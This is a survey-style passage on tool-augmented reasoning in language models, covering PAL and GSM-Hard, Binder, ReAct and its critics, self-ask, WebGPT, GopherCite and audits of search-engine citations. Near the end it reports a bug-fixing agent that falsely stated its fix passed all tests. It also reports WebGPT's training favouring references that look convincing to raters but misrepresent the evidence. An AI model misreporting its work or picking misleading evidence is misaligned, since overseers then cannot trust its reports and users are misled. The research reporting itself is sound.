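The small numbers in GSM8K make it a poor test of arithmetic. Gao and colleagues made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each of its 1,319 test questions with a random number of up to seven digits. If Olivia starts with $15,687 instead of $23, for example, she ends up with $15,672.

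Every changed question also needed a new answer. For 71% of the questions, PAL had already written a program that answered the original correctly, so Gao and colleagues put the new number into that program and ran it again. For most of the rest, they sampled more programs until one solved the original, then did the same. They labelled by hand the 50 questions that PAL had not solved after 100 attempts, so PAL's programs supplied about 96% of the labels. A program that reached the right answer to the original question through faulty reasoning could give a wrong answer for the new number, so Gao and colleagues read 25 of the programs and found them all correct.

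On GSM-Hard, direct prompting scored 5.0%, chain of thought about 23% and PAL about 61%. (The paper's text and tables give slightly different scores: 20.1%, 23.1% and 23.3% for chain of thought, and 61.2% and 61.5% for PAL.) Putting large numbers in the worked examples raised the chain-of-thought score by only half a percentage point.

Gao and colleagues concluded that the main problem was arithmetic. They compared Codex's reasoning on 25 questions with the original numbers and with larger ones, and judged it nearly identical in 16. But in at least one of the pairs they print as identical, the reasoning differs. In a question where Pete buys two boxes of contact lenses at a 10% discount, the model ignores the discount in the original version. In the version with the larger price, it applies the discount but counts the cost of only one box. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*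 (2025) also casts doubt on the idea that larger numbers affect only the arithmetic. It separated logical errors from other errors in GSM8K problems with different ranges of numbers, and found that the logic got worse as well, though most of the models it tested were small.

Changing one number without regard to the others also made some questions absurd. One is about a rink with 75 bumper cars, 12 of them red. There are 2 fewer green cars than red ones and 3 times as many blue cars as green ones, and the rest are yellow. GSM-Hard changes the number of red cars to 9,318,738 but leaves the total at 75. Following the same steps gives −46,593,607 yellow cars, which is impossible. A person would more likely say that the question makes no sense, but Codex's chain of thought gave −55,828,829, which also contains an arithmetic mistake.

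*MARIO* (2024) makes this objection in general terms. Its method combines code with a written analysis of whether the result is physically possible, so the model may round a fractional number of people or decline to give a negative age. These answers are scored as wrong on GSM-Hard. *MARIO* advises against using the dataset until it is fixed.

Some GSM-Hard labels are wrong even by the dataset's own standard. *An Empirical Study of Data Ability Boundary in LLMs' Math Reasoning* (2024) reports a model that scored 70.3% on GSM8K and 54.8% on GSM-Hard. Using the model's results before any rounding or removal of minus signs, as the labels do, raised the GSM-Hard score to 63.3%. The study then checked the first 50 questions the model had got wrong and found errors in 25 of the labels, where the question contained a new number but the program behind the label still used an old one. The sample included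 only the model's mistakes, so the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset must be lower.

GSM-Hard probably exaggerates PAL's lead. The same model and the same style of prompt produced both the labels and PAL's answers, so the labels and answers would tend to agree even where the right response was to reject the question. But this is unlikely to account for most of the 38-point difference, especially since programs also had a large advantage on FinQA, where PAL was not used to produce the labels.

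### Binder

PAL's programs can use facts about the world only if the model writes them into the code. In *Binding Language Models in Symbolic Languages*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) present Binder, which lets a running program call the language model. They used it mainly to answer questions about tables, with programs written in SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

In their main example, a table lists shirts with their sales and the countries that made them, and the question asks for the best-selling shirt from North America that contains no chemicals. SQL can sort the shirts by sales, but the table does not give each country's continent. Codex therefore writes a query with two gaps, one of which is a call containing the question "North America?" and the column of countries. When the query runs, Codex answers this call with yes or no for each country. The answers become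 a new column, which SQL can filter on like any other. A second kind of call returns a single value, such as which shirt is most suitable for a formal event.

Cheng and colleagues put 14 worked examples in the prompt, sampled 20 programs for each question and took a majority vote over the results. On WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables from Wikipedia, Codex scored 48.7% when it answered directly, 61.1% with ordinary SQL and 64.6% with Binder. On TabFact, where the task is to decide whether a statement about a table is true, the corresponding scores were 72.6%, 80.7% and 85.1%.

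About a fifth of the questions in WikiTableQuestions cannot be answered in plain SQL. On those in the development set, SQL scored 31.2% and Binder 41.3%, but Codex answering directly, without a program, scored 40.3%, only one point below Binder. On the questions that SQL can answer, Codex answering directly scored 53.4% and Binder 71.8%.

SQL programs correctly answered 31.2% of the questions that SQL could not express, but some did so for the wrong reason. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 of these questions that both SQL and Binder had answered correctly, and found that 33% of the SQL programs were spurious, compared with 12% of Binder's. A comparison of accuracy alone would have missed this difference.

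Binder can also handle tables too large for the model to read. The prompt contains only the first three rows, which show Codex what the columns look like, and SQL processes the rest. When Cheng and colleagues extended tables to as many as 500 rows, Binder lost only a little accuracy, while direct answering got much worse.

The drawback is that some steps in a Binder program are again the model's own predictions. A checker can see that Codex answered "yes" for Mexico, but rerunning the SQL does not show that the answer is right. Among 100 wrong answers from Binder, Cheng and colleagues found 15 where the program was correct but its execution was not, an error that cannot occur with a correct PAL program. Another 32 programs lacked a call to the model that they needed. Binder programs also vary in how much they execute as code, and a valid one can consist of a single model call containing the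 whole question and table, which is the same as asking the model directly.

### When programs help

The results so far suggest that programs help when a model can code reasonably well and the problem contains something hard to calculate in text. Chen and colleagues sorted AQuA questions by type and found the largest gains on equations, combinatorics, symbolic problems and repeated operations. Programs and chains of thought did about equally well on plain arithmetic, probability and geometry. Chen and colleagues expected programs to be a poor choice for questions that depend on common sense.

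Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Program-of-Thought Works for Reasoning?*, looked at the complexity of the code itself. They score a program by multiplying two numbers, one for its structure and one for its logic. The structural score depends on the size, variety and depth of the tree that represents the program's syntax. The logical score combines two older measures from software engineering:

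D = (n₁ / 2) × (N₂ / n₂) and V = E − N + 2

Here n₁ is the number of different operators, N₂ is the total number of operands (the names and values that the operators act on), and n₂ is the number of different operands. V is the number of routes through a program, calculated from a diagram with N points and E connections. The bagel program runs straight through six statements, so N = 6, E = 5 and V = 1. Each simple "if" would add one to V. The program's D is about 2.3 if the equals sign counts as an operator.

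Bi and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 61,000 maths problems with solutions in code. They trained LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters on equally large sets of simple, medium and complex solutions. The medium solutions produced the best results on all four test sets, though the difference was small at 65 billion parameters. The simple solutions were mostly text with hardly any code, and Bi and colleagues think the complex ones were too difficult for the smaller models to learn from.

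Despite the title, this is evidence about training data. A model that learns best from medium-complexity code will not necessarily do best with medium-complexity examples in its prompt. Bi and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on written solutions and found that code worked better, but an interpreter ran the code, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from writing the steps as code and how much came from running them.

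### What execution adds for newer models

The scores from 2022 are now out of date. In a later version of the Program of Thoughts paper, GPT-4 solved 92.0% of GSM8K with an ordinary chain of thought, 20 points more than PAL achieved with Codex and an interpreter, and 97.2% with programs. At this level, defects in the test matter as much as differences between methods. Stanford AI Lab's *fantastic bugs* counts 88 flawed GSM8K questions, some of them ambiguous and others with incorrect answer keys. In its comparison of models, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, moved from the third-lowest score to the second-highest after the benchmark was corrected.

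GPT-4's gain from programs depended on the task. It was 15.8 points on FinQA, 12 points on AQuA and 0.4 points on SVAMP, where chain of thought already scored 97.0%. A stronger model could do easy sums almost as well without the interpreter, but still gained a lot from it on financial calculations.

Small models still have more to gain on ordinary maths problems. In *ARCHER*, Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained models with fewer than 10 billion parameters to call a calculator as they work. Software first converts existing written solutions into sequences of actions, such as making a plan, calling the calculator, checking a result and giving the answer. The models learn to imitate these sequences. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers and properly formed calculator calls, and discourages unnecessary calls. Unlike PAL, ARCHER gives the model each result before it writes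 the next step.

The 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 solved 83.7% of GSM8K with ARCHER, compared with 72.8% after ordinary training on written solutions. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, its score rose from 6 to 13, and Falcon-H1R-7B's rose from 20 to 23. CoA, another method that uses tools, scored 11 and 22 with the same two models. ARCHER also improved two models already trained specifically for reasoning, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL, on all eight benchmarks.

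These comparisons do not isolate the calculator's effect. ARCHER's models had both the calculator and reinforcement learning, while the models that learned from written solutions had neither, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training. With Falcon-H1R-7B, ARCHER and CoA differ by one problem on AIME (3.3 percentage points), a difference that could easily be chance.

Much larger reasoning models probably make fewer mistakes in short calculations, so a calculator would help them less. A full interpreter is more useful to them than a calculator because it can test thousands of cases in a loop or solve an equation exactly. Doing that work in text would be slow even for a model that never made an arithmetic mistake.

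## Alternating thoughts, actions and observations

A PAL program runs from start to finish before the model receives any result. This works for a word problem, because the question contains all the numbers, but not for questions like the one about the Lost Gravity roller coaster, where one search depends on the result of another. ReAct gives the model each result before it writes the next step.

### Thoughts as actions

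Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, begin with a standard description of an agent, a system that takes actions in an environment and receives observations from it. At step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ on the basis of its context, which is the sequence of everything it has observed and done so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Ordinarily the agent chooses from a fixed set A of possible actions, such as searches. ReAct enlarges this set to

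Â = A ∪ L

where L is the set of all possible pieces of text. An action from L is a thought. It does nothing to the environment and returns no observation. It only extends the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), and the model reads it before choosing the next step.

A ReAct trace therefore contains both executed steps, which a checker can repeat, and free text.

For their main experiments, Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM-540B with a few solved examples instead of training a model. They wrote the examples by working through the tasks and typing their thoughts above their actions. They used six examples for HotpotQA, whose questions each need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. They used three for FEVER, where the task is to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information.

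For both tasks, the model had three commands. `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name, or a list of similar names if none exists. `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the "find" function in a browser. `finish[answer]` ends the task. Yao and colleagues deliberately made this much weaker than a good search engine, so that the model would have to work out in words which page it needed.

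### One question from start to finish

One of the HotpotQA examples in the prompt asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. (An orogeny is an episode of mountain building.) In shortened form, the solution runs as follows:

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Find the area that the eastern sector extends into, then its elevation range | `search[Colorado orogeny]` | An episode of mountain building in Colorado and surrounding areas |
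| This does not mention the eastern sector, so look that up | `lookup[eastern sector]` | The eastern sector extends into the High Plains |
| Find the elevation range of the High Plains | `search[High Plains]` | The name refers to one of two distinct land regions |
| Search for the High Plains in the United States instead | `search[High Plains (United States)]` | They rise from around 1,800 to 7,000 ft |
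| That is the answer | `finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]` | |

The first thought is a plan, the second records that something is missing, and the fourth deals with an ambiguous name.

A checker can repeat all four lookups and see whether each thought fits the text that came back. The fourth thought picks the American region without giving a reason, so the checker has to supply one, which is easy here because Colorado is in the United States.

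### Results on HotpotQA and FEVER

Yao and colleagues made the comparison prompts by deleting parts of the same examples. The chain-of-thought prompt has no actions or observations. The "actions only" prompt has no thoughts, which makes it loosely similar to WebGPT. The figures are percentages, and a HotpotQA answer counts as correct only if it matches the answer key exactly.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
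|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought, vote among 21 attempts | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Vote first, ReAct if there is no clear winner | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct first, vote if it gives no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Best supervised systems | 67.5 | 89.5 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than chain of thought, even though only ReAct could consult Wikipedia. It did better on FEVER, where a claim may differ from the truth by a small detail. One false claim is that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. With chain of thought, the model agreed with the date. With ReAct, it found the page, noted that the film was from 2007 and rejected the claim. Looking up the fact was not enough here, because with actions only, the model searched for the same page and still answered that Wikipedia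 supported the claim.

The best results came from combining the model's own knowledge with search. One combination samples 21 chains of thought and switches to ReAct if the most common answer gets less than half of the votes, since such disagreement suggests that the model's own knowledge is insufficient. The other starts with ReAct and switches to a vote among chains of thought if ReAct has not finished after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. Both still scored far below systems trained on the two datasets.

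Training also changed how ReAct compared with the other methods. With examples in the prompt, ReAct was the worst of the four basic methods on the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM. After Yao and colleagues trained these models on 3,000 ReAct trajectories (complete traces from question to answer) that ended in correct answers, it became the best. The trained 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the trained 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B. Training on plain answers or chains of thought worked much less well. They suggest that such training mostly teaches a model to memorise facts, some of them false, whereas ReAct trajectories teach it how to look facts up. But they selected the trajectories by their final answers, so some probably contained bad reasoning.

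### 200 trajectories labelled by hand

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with chain of thought on HotpotQA by hand-labelling 50 correct and 50 incorrect trajectories from each method. They used "hallucinated" for reasoning or facts that the model made up.

| Result | Label | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Correct reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Correct answer | Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
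| Wrong answer | Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| Wrong answer | Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Wrong answer | Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Wrong answer | Right in substance but did not match the answer key | 29% | 28% |

Made-up facts were the main cause of failure for chain of thought, and the labellers found none in ReAct's failures. But ReAct had more reasoning failures. In one common pattern, the model repeated the same thoughts and actions and never got out of the loop. It also had trouble recovering when a search failed, such as when it looked for a nonexistent page called "goddess frigg".

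The difference in hallucination among wrong answers, 0% against 56%, is far too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. The difference among correct answers could be due to chance, because 6% and 14% of 50 trajectories are only three and seven. If the two methods had the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would still appear nearly a third of the time.

The labels are also open to doubt. Yao and colleagues were judging their own method, and they could tell from a trajectory's format which method had produced it. The figures of 47%, 23% and 29% cannot be shares of exactly 50 trajectories, since each trajectory would count for 2%. Oddly, ReAct had made-up content in three correct trajectories and in no wrong ones, although a false fact should make a wrong answer more likely. Some hallucinations in the failures may have been labelled as reasoning errors.

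If the labels are taken at face value, the two methods perform almost equally on HotpotQA when only correct answers with correct reasoning and facts count. ReAct's score falls from 27.4% to 25.8%, and chain of thought's from 29.4% to 25.3%. ReAct's correct answers may be less likely to come with faulty reasoning or facts, which would help a checker, but the sample is too small to establish this.

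### Telling retrieved facts from recalled ones

Yao and colleagues claim that people can readily tell which information in a ReAct trace came from the model and which came from outside. They support this with examples but did not test it on readers. The layout helps, because everything Wikipedia returned appears in the observations, but the thoughts mix retrieved facts with facts the model recalled, without marking which is which.

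One of the paper's own examples shows how this can mislead. The question is which board game came out first, *San Marco* or *About Time*. The search for San Marco returns a page about a district of Venice, and the search for About Time finds nothing. The model then writes, "About Time is a 2013 film. So San Marco came out first." The first sentence looks like a fact from a search result, but no search returned it. The final answer matches the answer key, even though neither the Venice page nor the claim about the film concerns a board game.

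A checker who compares each thought with the observation above it will catch this, but someone who reads only the thoughts may assume that the date came from Wikipedia. ReAct lets readers trace a fact to its source, but they still have to make the comparison themselves, which is manageable for a trace of three or four steps.

### Self-ask

Press and colleagues introduced a similar method, self-ask, in 2022. *Graph Elicitation for Guiding Multi-Step Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) describes how the model splits a question into sub-questions and gets the answers through Google's search interface. Self-ask differs from ReAct mainly in how it forms the search query. According to *Hierarchical Retrieval-Augmented Generation Model with Rethink for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2024), self-ask searches for the sub-question itself, while ReAct extracts a query from it.

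For the question about the Colorado orogeny, self-ask might send "What area does the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extend into?" as its first search. ReAct's first search was "Colorado orogeny". A checker can see from the self-ask query exactly what the step was meant to find, but with ReAct has to read the thought to learn this. However, ReAct's thoughts can also be used to record that a page lacked the needed fact or that a name was ambiguous, and to change the plan.

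A model can also write self-ask's sub-questions and answers in a single call, without searching. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) tested this form with examples from the original self-ask prompts and with the background text supplied in advance. On HotpotQA, the single-call form scored 57.0% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 70.0% with a 70-billion-parameter model. The study's own method, which organises the reasoning around the database query language SPARQL, scored 70.6% and 80.2%. These scores are not comparable with ReAct's 27.4%, because ReAct had to find its own sources. The single-call trace may look like a series of lookups, but it contains no executed steps, because the model wrote both the questions and the answers.

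### Household tasks and online shopping

Yao and colleagues also tested ReAct on two tasks that require acting as well as finding facts. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, with goals like putting a clean knife on a countertop. The model types commands like "go to cabinet 1", and some games take an expert more than 50 steps. WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the model must buy an item that fits a customer's description. Because these tasks can involve many actions, the model decides when to write a thought.

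ReAct succeeded in 71% of 134 ALFWorld games with the best of six prompts, 57% on average and 48% with the worst. With the thoughts removed from the examples, the best prompt reached 45%. BUTLER, an earlier system trained on about 100,000 expert games for each type of task, reached 37% in its best run. The paper's headline gain of 34 points compares ReAct's best prompt with BUTLER's best run. On WebShop, ReAct bought a fully suitable product 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% without thoughts, about 29% for two trained systems and 59.6% for human experts.

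A pair of ALFWorld runs suggests how thoughts might help. Without thoughts, the model picked up a knife, went to a countertop and tried to clean the knife there, although the sink was somewhere else. Nothing happened, and it repeated the same commands until the game ended. With ReAct, it wrote that it had the knife and next needed to go to the sink, then went there.

The content of the thoughts also seemed to matter. In another version, the thoughts could only restate the overall goal and the current subgoal, not work out when a subgoal was complete or where an object was likely to be. This version scored 53% with its best prompt. In the knife game, it kept writing that it needed "a clean knife", but it picked up a dirty one and tried to put it on the countertop without washing it.

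### Editing a thought

If the model acts on its thoughts, a person should be able to correct its behaviour by changing them. Yao and colleagues tried this in one ALFWorld game that ReAct had failed. A person deleted a made-up sentence from the thought at step 17 and added hints to the thought at step 23, and the model then completed the task. Editing two thoughts took much less work than typing dozens of commands would have.

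This is a single run, and Yao and colleagues left a systematic study for later. The person had to find the false sentence in the trace and know enough about the game to write useful hints. The successful run included both edits, so it is unclear whether deleting the false sentence would have been enough. The run shows that editing a thought can change what the model does next, but it is harder to tell whether the model's original thoughts explain its original actions.

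### Do the thoughts explain the gains?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, argued that interleaving thoughts with actions does not account for ReAct's performance on ALFWorld. They kept ReAct's software and changed only the worked examples in the prompt, normally two examples of the same type of task as the new game. In one version, they gathered all the thoughts into a single plan at the start of each example. In another, they replaced the thoughts with a placebo, an instruction to take a deep breath and work on the problem step by step. They also tried replacing object names with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", and using examples of a different type of task.

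The same researchers' journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added WebShop, more models and prompts without thoughts. The table gives some of its ALFWorld success rates, in percent.

| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | One plan at the start | Placebo | Synonyms | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
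| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 47.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 6.6 |

GPT-4 did far better without thoughts than with them. All three OpenAI models also did better with one plan at the start than with thoughts spread through the game. Every model's success rate fell below 10% when the examples came from a different task, even though the tasks share up to 80% of their actions. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to put two there.

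The models also often failed to act sensibly on what they had written. The command that followed a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct and about 80% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo. In one failed game, a model that was supposed to put a pencil on a shelf wrote that shelf 1 was empty and that it therefore needed to find another shelf.

Verma and colleagues concluded that ReAct's performance comes from the similarity between the examples and the new task, not from interleaved reasoning. The evidence that similarity matters is strong, but their dismissal of interleaved reasoning is too sweeping. With placebo thoughts, Claude 3 Opus won 18 of its 60 games instead of 34, so the content of the thoughts apparently affected that model's performance. Similarity also cannot explain the original difference between 45% and 71%, because Yao and colleagues built both prompts from the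 same example games. More likely, PaLM benefited from the thoughts and several later models did not. Nobody can rerun the original comparison, because PaLM is no longer available.

Some of these scores also reflect whether a model used the required format. GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld with every prompt because it added explanations to its commands, which made them unreadable to the software. The samples were also small. GPT-4 and Claude played only 60 games per prompt, but the confidence intervals in the journal version are as narrow as 100 games would give. On WebShop, every score was below 10%. GPT-4 made four successful purchases in 50 attempts without thoughts (8%) and two in 50 with ReAct (4%).

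The critique covers planning tasks, where a single plan at the start can work because the house changes only when the model changes it. But for a question like the one about the Colorado orogeny, the next search may depend on the previous result. Even if interleaved thoughts add little there, the model still needs to receive the observations one at a time.

### The loop in current agents

*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls ReAct "a canonical control loop" for tool use based on prompting. Newer models use much the same loop without ReAct's handwritten examples. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of models from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes it with this rule:

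Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ⊕ [rₜ, aₜ] ⊕ [oₜ]

Hₜ is the history the model reads at turn t, rₜ is its reasoning, aₜ is its tool call, oₜ is the tool's output, and ⊕ means adding to the end. As in ReAct, all earlier thoughts stay in the context. Some other systems delete only the reasoning from earlier turns, which saves space but prevents the model from building on its earlier analysis.

*DeepTool* (2026) compared the two approaches in a model trained to reason between tool calls. Keeping the thoughts gave better results on all seven benchmarks. According to the study, the model otherwise has to reconstruct its partial conclusions from the tool outputs. This is some evidence against extending Verma and colleagues' conclusion to current models. A model trained to use its own thoughts may benefit from them more than one that imitates two examples in a prompt.

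Explicit thinking can make an agent perform worse. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where a model did a calculation in its reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer, although the same model had correctly called the code tool when run without explicit thinking. In other cases, the model worded a search to confirm what it already believed, or decided that a document was inaccessible and never tried to open it. These cases were selected, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

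An agent can also misreport a tool's output in its thoughts. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) examined the traces of agents that fix software bugs. One of them, RepairAgent, which used GPT-3.5, wrote that its fix had worked and all the tests had passed. At the next step, it wrote that the bug was still there. Such contradictions were rare in the other two agents, but anyone checking a trace like this should read the test results rather than rely on the agent's account of them.

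Comparing thoughts with observations takes longer as traces grow. The original HotpotQA experiment had a limit of seven steps, and fewer than 1% of the correct trajectories used all seven. Each thought was usually a sentence or two, so a person could read a whole trace in a minute. The length of a current agent's trace depends on the task and on how much the model may write at each turn. If an agent took 50 turns and wrote 300 words before each tool call, a checker would have to compare 15,000 words of thoughts with 50 tool outputs, some of which might be entire files or web pages.

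## Search results and quotations as evidence for a human judge

ReAct's searches return Wikipedia sentences for the model to read. OpenAI's WebGPT also saves some of the passages it finds for a person, who reads them alongside the answer and judges whether they support it.

### Browsing and quoting in WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. At each step, the model reads a summary of the browser's state, including the question, its past actions and the text at its current place on the page. It then issues one command.

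| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Microsoft's Bing |
| Click on a link | Opens another page |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where some text occurs |
| Quote | Saves a passage from the page as a reference |
| Scroll, top, back | Moves around the page or returns to the previous one |
| End: answer | Stops browsing and starts the answer |
| End: nonsense or controversial | Stops without answering |

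To quote a passage, the model types either the whole passage or only its opening and closing words. Software looks for the passage on the page, ignoring capitalization and spacing. If it finds a match, it saves the extract with the page's title and domain name. When browsing ends, the model receives only the question and the saved extracts, and writes its answer from them.

The references were meant to make factual accuracy easier to judge. Nakano and colleagues paid contractors to compare pairs of answers. They thought independent research into every claim would be difficult and subjective, so the contractors instead judged whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or common knowledge. The contractors also rated how much they trusted the sources. Each comparison still took about ten minutes, and two contractors agreed 73% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

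WebGPT first learned to browse by imitating about 6,000 demonstrations from people using the same commands. A reward model then learned to predict which answers people would prefer, using only the contractors' overall preferences from the comparisons and not their judgements of individual claims. The best version, with 175 billion parameters, writes 64 answers to each question and returns the one with the highest predicted score.

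Most of the questions came from ELI5, a collection from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues removed the references for the Reddit comparison, so it doesn't show that the quotations helped. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. WebGPT did better than GPT-3 but worse than people. The team did not directly measure how often WebGPT made things up on ELI5, because contractors found subtle fabrications hard to spot.

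Nakano and colleagues warned that their training method rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even when those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. For example, when asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". They also worried that citations would make its false answers look more authoritative.

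The quotations are supposed to inform the rater's judgement, which is also used to train the model to choose quotations. This is an example of Stuhlmüller and Byun's concern about systems whose intermediate steps are trained on ratings of the final answer.

### Exact quotations in GopherCite

DeepMind's GopherCite gives a short answer, the title of a document and one quotation from it. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues built it from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and described it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). The software sends the user's question to Google unchanged and shows the model long extracts from the results, so the model does no browsing itself.

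When GopherCite writes a quotation, the software restricts it to text that occurs in the source document. Without this restriction, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after its first stage of training.

GopherCite writes its answer before the quotation, whereas WebGPT collects its quotations first. GopherCite's quotation gives the reader something to check the answer against, but Menick and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee that the quotation was the reason for the answer.

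Human raters judged each of GopherCite's responses in two ways. An answer is plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation. It is supported if the quotation is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true. A response can pass either test and fail the other. Asked when the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", GopherCite gave a date in March 1977, which is plausible, but the lines it quoted contain no date. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it answered that they are the only fruit that does. The quotation supported that claim, but the claim doesn't answer the question.

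As with WebGPT, a reward model learned to predict the raters' preferences, and GopherCite used it to choose among many candidate answers. Both the raters and the reward model were given the quotation but not the rest of the document, so neither could take account of a contradiction in the next paragraph.

On 115 factual questions from Google users, raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported when it chose the best of 64 attempts, compared with 50% when it used its first attempt. Answers and paragraphs selected by people scored 83.5%, but the sample is too small to establish a difference from 80%. On 121 ELI5 questions, which call for longer explanations, GopherCite scored 67%.

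The raters were clearly reading the quotations. When Menick and colleagues paired each correct answer with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, the raters accepted only 3.5% of the answers.

GopherCite can also reply "I don't know", which it does when the reward model's score for its best attempt falls below a chosen threshold. When the threshold was set so that it answered 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers to the factual questions and more than 80% of its answers to the ELI5 questions passed. Readers therefore see fewer badly supported answers, but the score is a prediction of human ratings, so a convincing false answer can still score above the threshold.

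### Supported but false

This problem appeared in GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA. Raters who saw its answers with their quotations judged 59.3% to be plausible and supported. When raters saw the answers without the quotations, next to lists of known correct and incorrect answers, they judged only 22.2% to be true and informative.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and accurately quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted both answers, although they had been told to reject any answer they knew to be false. Their comments suggest they noticed the problem.

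Menick and colleagues attribute part of the problem to GopherCite having to support its answers with quotations. Hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so it has nothing to quote for the true answer. It did better on the question of how much of their brain people use, because it could quote an article debunking the 10% myth.

A single accurate quotation can also mislead by omission. Menick and colleagues give the example of citing one study when several others have failed to replicate it.

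### Auditing citations in AI search engines

By early 2023, several companies offered search engines that wrote answers with citations. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested four of them with 1,450 queries each, ranging from ordinary Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four annotators compared the answers with the cited pages.

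They measured two things. Citation recall is the share of sentences about the world that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they belong to:

precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

N is the number of citations, and T_fs is the number that support their whole sentence. T_ps is the number that support only part of their sentence, where the sentence's citations together support all of it. For example, if a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit, both citations count toward T_ps.

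| Search engine | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5 | 74.5 | 4.50 |

On average, only about half of the sentences were fully supported by their citations, and a quarter of the citations did not support their sentence. YouChat, which cited very little, greatly lowers the average share of fully supported sentences. The other three systems average 65%.

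A search engine's answer included the claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of an exoplanet. But the NASA page it cited was about researchers using Webb to confirm an exoplanet for the first time. The page is real, relevant and reliable, so a reader who only glanced at the link would have had no reason to suspect an error.

Liu and colleagues also found that annotators rated engines with more precise citations as less useful, with a correlation of −0.96. The correlation is based on only four averages, and the usefulness scores differ by less than 0.3 points, so it is weak evidence of a general rule. Their explanation is still reasonable. Bing Chat often copied or closely paraphrased its sources, which makes a citation accurate even if the copied text is irrelevant. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society,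 it copied statements about biological evolution.

All four products have since changed or been overtaken. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit from Salesforce AI Research, covered later systems, including GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini. It tested ordinary AI search and "deep research" agents, which search many pages and write a long report. It split each answer into statements, then recorded which sources each statement cited and which sources supported it. A language model made these judgements after being tested for agreement with human raters.

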